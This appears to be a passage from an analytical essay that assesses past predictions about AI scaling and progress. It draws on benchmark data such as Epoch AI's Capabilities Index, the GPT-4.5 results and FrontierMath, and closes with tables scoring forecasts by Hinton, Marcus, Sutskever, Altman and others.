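Supporters made mistakes too, usually by setting dates too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better within five years, as quoted in Nautilus. In 2022 Marcus noted that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

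Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), often quoted in favour of scaling language models, argues more generally that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He named two such methods, search and learning. Reasoning models that try several approaches before answering fit this claim at least as well as larger pretrained models do. Sutton doubts that language models are the right path.

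Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis", written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, was closer to a prediction about pretraining. He argued that once researchers had a scalable architecture, they could train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. This prediction clearly succeeded with GPT-4.

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter to a sceptical article that "The Game is Over!" and that it was now all about scale. His list of remaining work included larger models, but also better memory, more kinds of data, greater efficiency and faster sampling. The list was so broad that almost any advance would count as a success for scaling.

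In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That did not happen, as AI systems' near-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games in spring 2026 showed. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said it might happen by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within a week that larger models were disappointing their developers. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was not reliably better at coding. Reuters reported that several laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to surpass GPT-4. Bloomberg added that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic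 had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus.

Ilya Sutskever's comments carried the most weight, because he had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling at OpenAI. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would "unquestionably end" for lack of new text. He expected agents, machine-written data and more computation when models answer to replace it. Altman responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall".

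Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that, until a month earlier, most of the industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future. They thought nobody knew whether scaling had ended, and they took the sudden reversal in opinion as a reason to trust insiders' forecasts less, whether optimistic or pessimistic. They also expected extra computation at the time of answering to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, such as in mathematics and programming, and less in writing or translation. Results since then largely agree with this expectation.

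### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. (Alan D. Thompson's catalogue of OpenAI's models lists both names.) Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the model had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose the cost, but The Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2024 that the company had done at least two large training runs for the project, and that a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone.

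The model was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The table shows the scores OpenAI published at launch. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is the mathematics competition, SWE-bench Verified is the programming test with real software faults, and SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers. OpenAI had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a month earlier.

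| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on every test, so pretraining had not stopped working. Under the 2022 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, so GPT-4.5's developers should have expected roughly this, a moderate, general improvement. The largest gain in knowledge was on SimpleQA, where reasoning at length helps little if the model doesn't know the fact. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 percent of everyday conversations.

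But on mathematics and code, a much smaller model trained to reason with reinforcement learning did far better at a small fraction of the price. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which cost $2 per million input tokens, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. For a time, then, developers had better uses for their money than making the pretrained model larger.

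Pretraining drew attention again in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 and Oriol Vinyals, one of its technical leaders, credited the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and later training. He said the step from the previous version was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He was promoting a product, and he did not say how much of the pretraining improvement came from size and how much from better methods and data.

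Sutskever refined his position the same month, telling Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. He then clarified online that scaling the present approach would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

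### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests are a poor way to measure progress over several years, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones score near 100 percent on easy ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. A statistical program estimates C, D and α from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of tests.

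If a test has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 on the index would score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the gains on the test shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7, so steady progress would look like diminishing returns on a chart of that one test.

The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, but cautions that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

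Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI separated models that reason before answering from those that do not. The leading reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. These trends can be used to check the claims of late 2024. GPT-4.5 (Orion) scored 137.6, slightly above the 135.6 that the trend for models without reasoning gave for its release date. The comparison slightly understates its lead, because GPT-4.5 was one of the models used to fit the trend. But o1 had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier, and Orion disappointed people mainly because reasoning models were improving so much faster.

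If progress had continued at the older pace, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146, roughly the level of o3 in April 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the trend for reasoning models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for November, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. Progress has therefore not slowed since the reports of late 2024, and it may have sped up again.

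Part of the gap between 168 and 174 in the latest comparison could be due to a change in Epoch AI's statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a new way of estimating the scores and their uncertainty.

A more basic objection is that a change in the index's slope might reflect the scale and not the systems, because the size of a point depends on the assumptions in the statistical model behind it. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. People also design new tests around what current models can almost do. METR's time horizon is less open to this objection, because hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller acceleration in that measure, about 40 percent from October 2024.

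The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of faster progress in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

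### FrontierMath and the forecasters

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in the same week as the slowdown reports. The best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. Fields Medalist Terence Tao had looked at some of the hardest and expected them to resist AI "for several years at least".

Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to most of it. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, released in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 percent. OpenAI's figure came from a different version that may have used much more computation.

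In July 2025 Epoch AI extended its FrontierMath benchmark with Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that would take specialists weeks to solve, and the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to the article. The correction addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty problems probably held down some of the earlier scores, but they cannot explain a rise from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent in 14 months.

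Forecasters also expected slower progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the probability at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 2.3 percent. An AI system won gold in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent test results again suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

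This is a reason to be careful with expert scepticism such as the AAAI survey, but does not refute it, because experts may be poor at predicting test scores over three years and still be right that present methods lack something general intelligence requires.

### What still supports the critics

Test scores have risen faster than most real-world effects. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic's reporting does not show even a sustained doubling of its research speed, though research should have become several times faster if writing code were the main obstacle. Choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results still take time.

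The same thing happens in other companies. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads of the software did not rise correspondingly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

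Sales of AI have grown much faster than that, though the growth is slowing. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 50 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing by 140 percent in a quarter earlier in the year. Growth of 50 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue fivefold in a year. Meanwhile, cheaper models with openly available parameters now account for over a third of the tokens that surveyed companies use, up from 23 percent a year ago. Many customers prefer a model that is good enough to the best one. This is a form of diminishing returns in what buyers gain from more capable models, not in developers' ability to build them.

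Running more copies of a model also seems to have diminishing returns. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from the available experiments that extra agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but add little on problems too hard for one agent. He says the data are limited and his conclusion may change. In his comparison of tests with real work, Naam also found that progress inside OpenAI had fallen well short of the rapid progress described in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario.

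In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because of the rising cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The index and METR's time horizon will provide a reasonable test of this prediction.

Most critics have not changed their minds about general intelligence. Yann LeCun still believes that enlarging language models will not produce it, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức. In September 2026, Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra had achieved it.

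### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives each forecast, the result that would count against it, and how it stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Wrong if | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years" | Radiologists were still needed to read scans in 2021 | Wrong on the date |
| Marcus | January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Deep learning kept improving on hard problems | Wrong for the following eight years |
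| Sutton | March 2019 | General methods that use computation win "by a large margin" | Methods built on human knowledge took the lead | Mostly right |
| Gwern | May 2020 | Ever larger networks will show more sophisticated behaviour | Larger models stopped improving | Right |
| Marcus in Nautilus | March 2022 | "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | The next larger models were much better at reasoning | Wrong about the next model |
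| De Freitas | May 2022 | "The Game is Over!" Scale will deliver general intelligence | Progress required a fundamentally different approach | Undecided |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | People still outperformed AI at many tasks in 2026 | Wrong |
| *AI scaling myths* | June 2024 | "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" | A larger model with no other major change reached AGI | Not refuted |
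| AAAI respondents | 2024–25 | Scaling "current AI approaches" is unlikely to yield AGI | Present methods reached AGI when enlarged | Undecided |
| Sutskever | November 2024 | Results from scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Larger pretrained models kept improving at the earlier rate | Doubtful |
| Altman | November 2024 | "there is no wall" | Progress slowed sharply | Right so far |
| Marcus | December 2024 | AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | AI does eight or more by then | Undecided |
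| Ord | 2026 | "appreciable slowing in 2027+" | The main trends continue through 2027 and beyond | Too early |

Several verdicts change with the meaning of the claim.

| Forecast | As a claim about pretraining alone | As a claim about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (Marcus, 2022) | Wrong about GPT-4, but a fair description of GPT-4.5's value for money | Wrong so far |
| A plateau (Sutskever, 2024) | Too strong for capability, but right about where developers would turn next | Wrong, though he did not claim it |
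| No wall (Altman, 2024) | Doubtful at the time, because the gains had become very expensive | Right so far |
| Larger networks are enough (Gwern, 2020) | Right up to GPT-4, and unproven since | Largely right, if reinforcement learning and reasoning count as scaling |
| The game is over (de Freitas, 2022) | Probably wrong, because the largest recent gains needed other methods | Undecided |

The critics were most accurate in predicting that enlarging pretrained models would become a poor way to improve them, and least accurate in inferring from this that progress would slow. Supporters were right that deep networks would keep improving as developers spent more on them, but pretraining on ever more text accounted for less of the improvement than many of them had expected.

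Musk and Hinton attached dates to their predictions, so they were wrong on either meaning. The claim in *AI scaling myths* is much harder to disprove, and it gets harder every year because leading developers now combine larger models with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. If one of their systems did reach general intelligence, critics could still say that scaling alone had not produced it.
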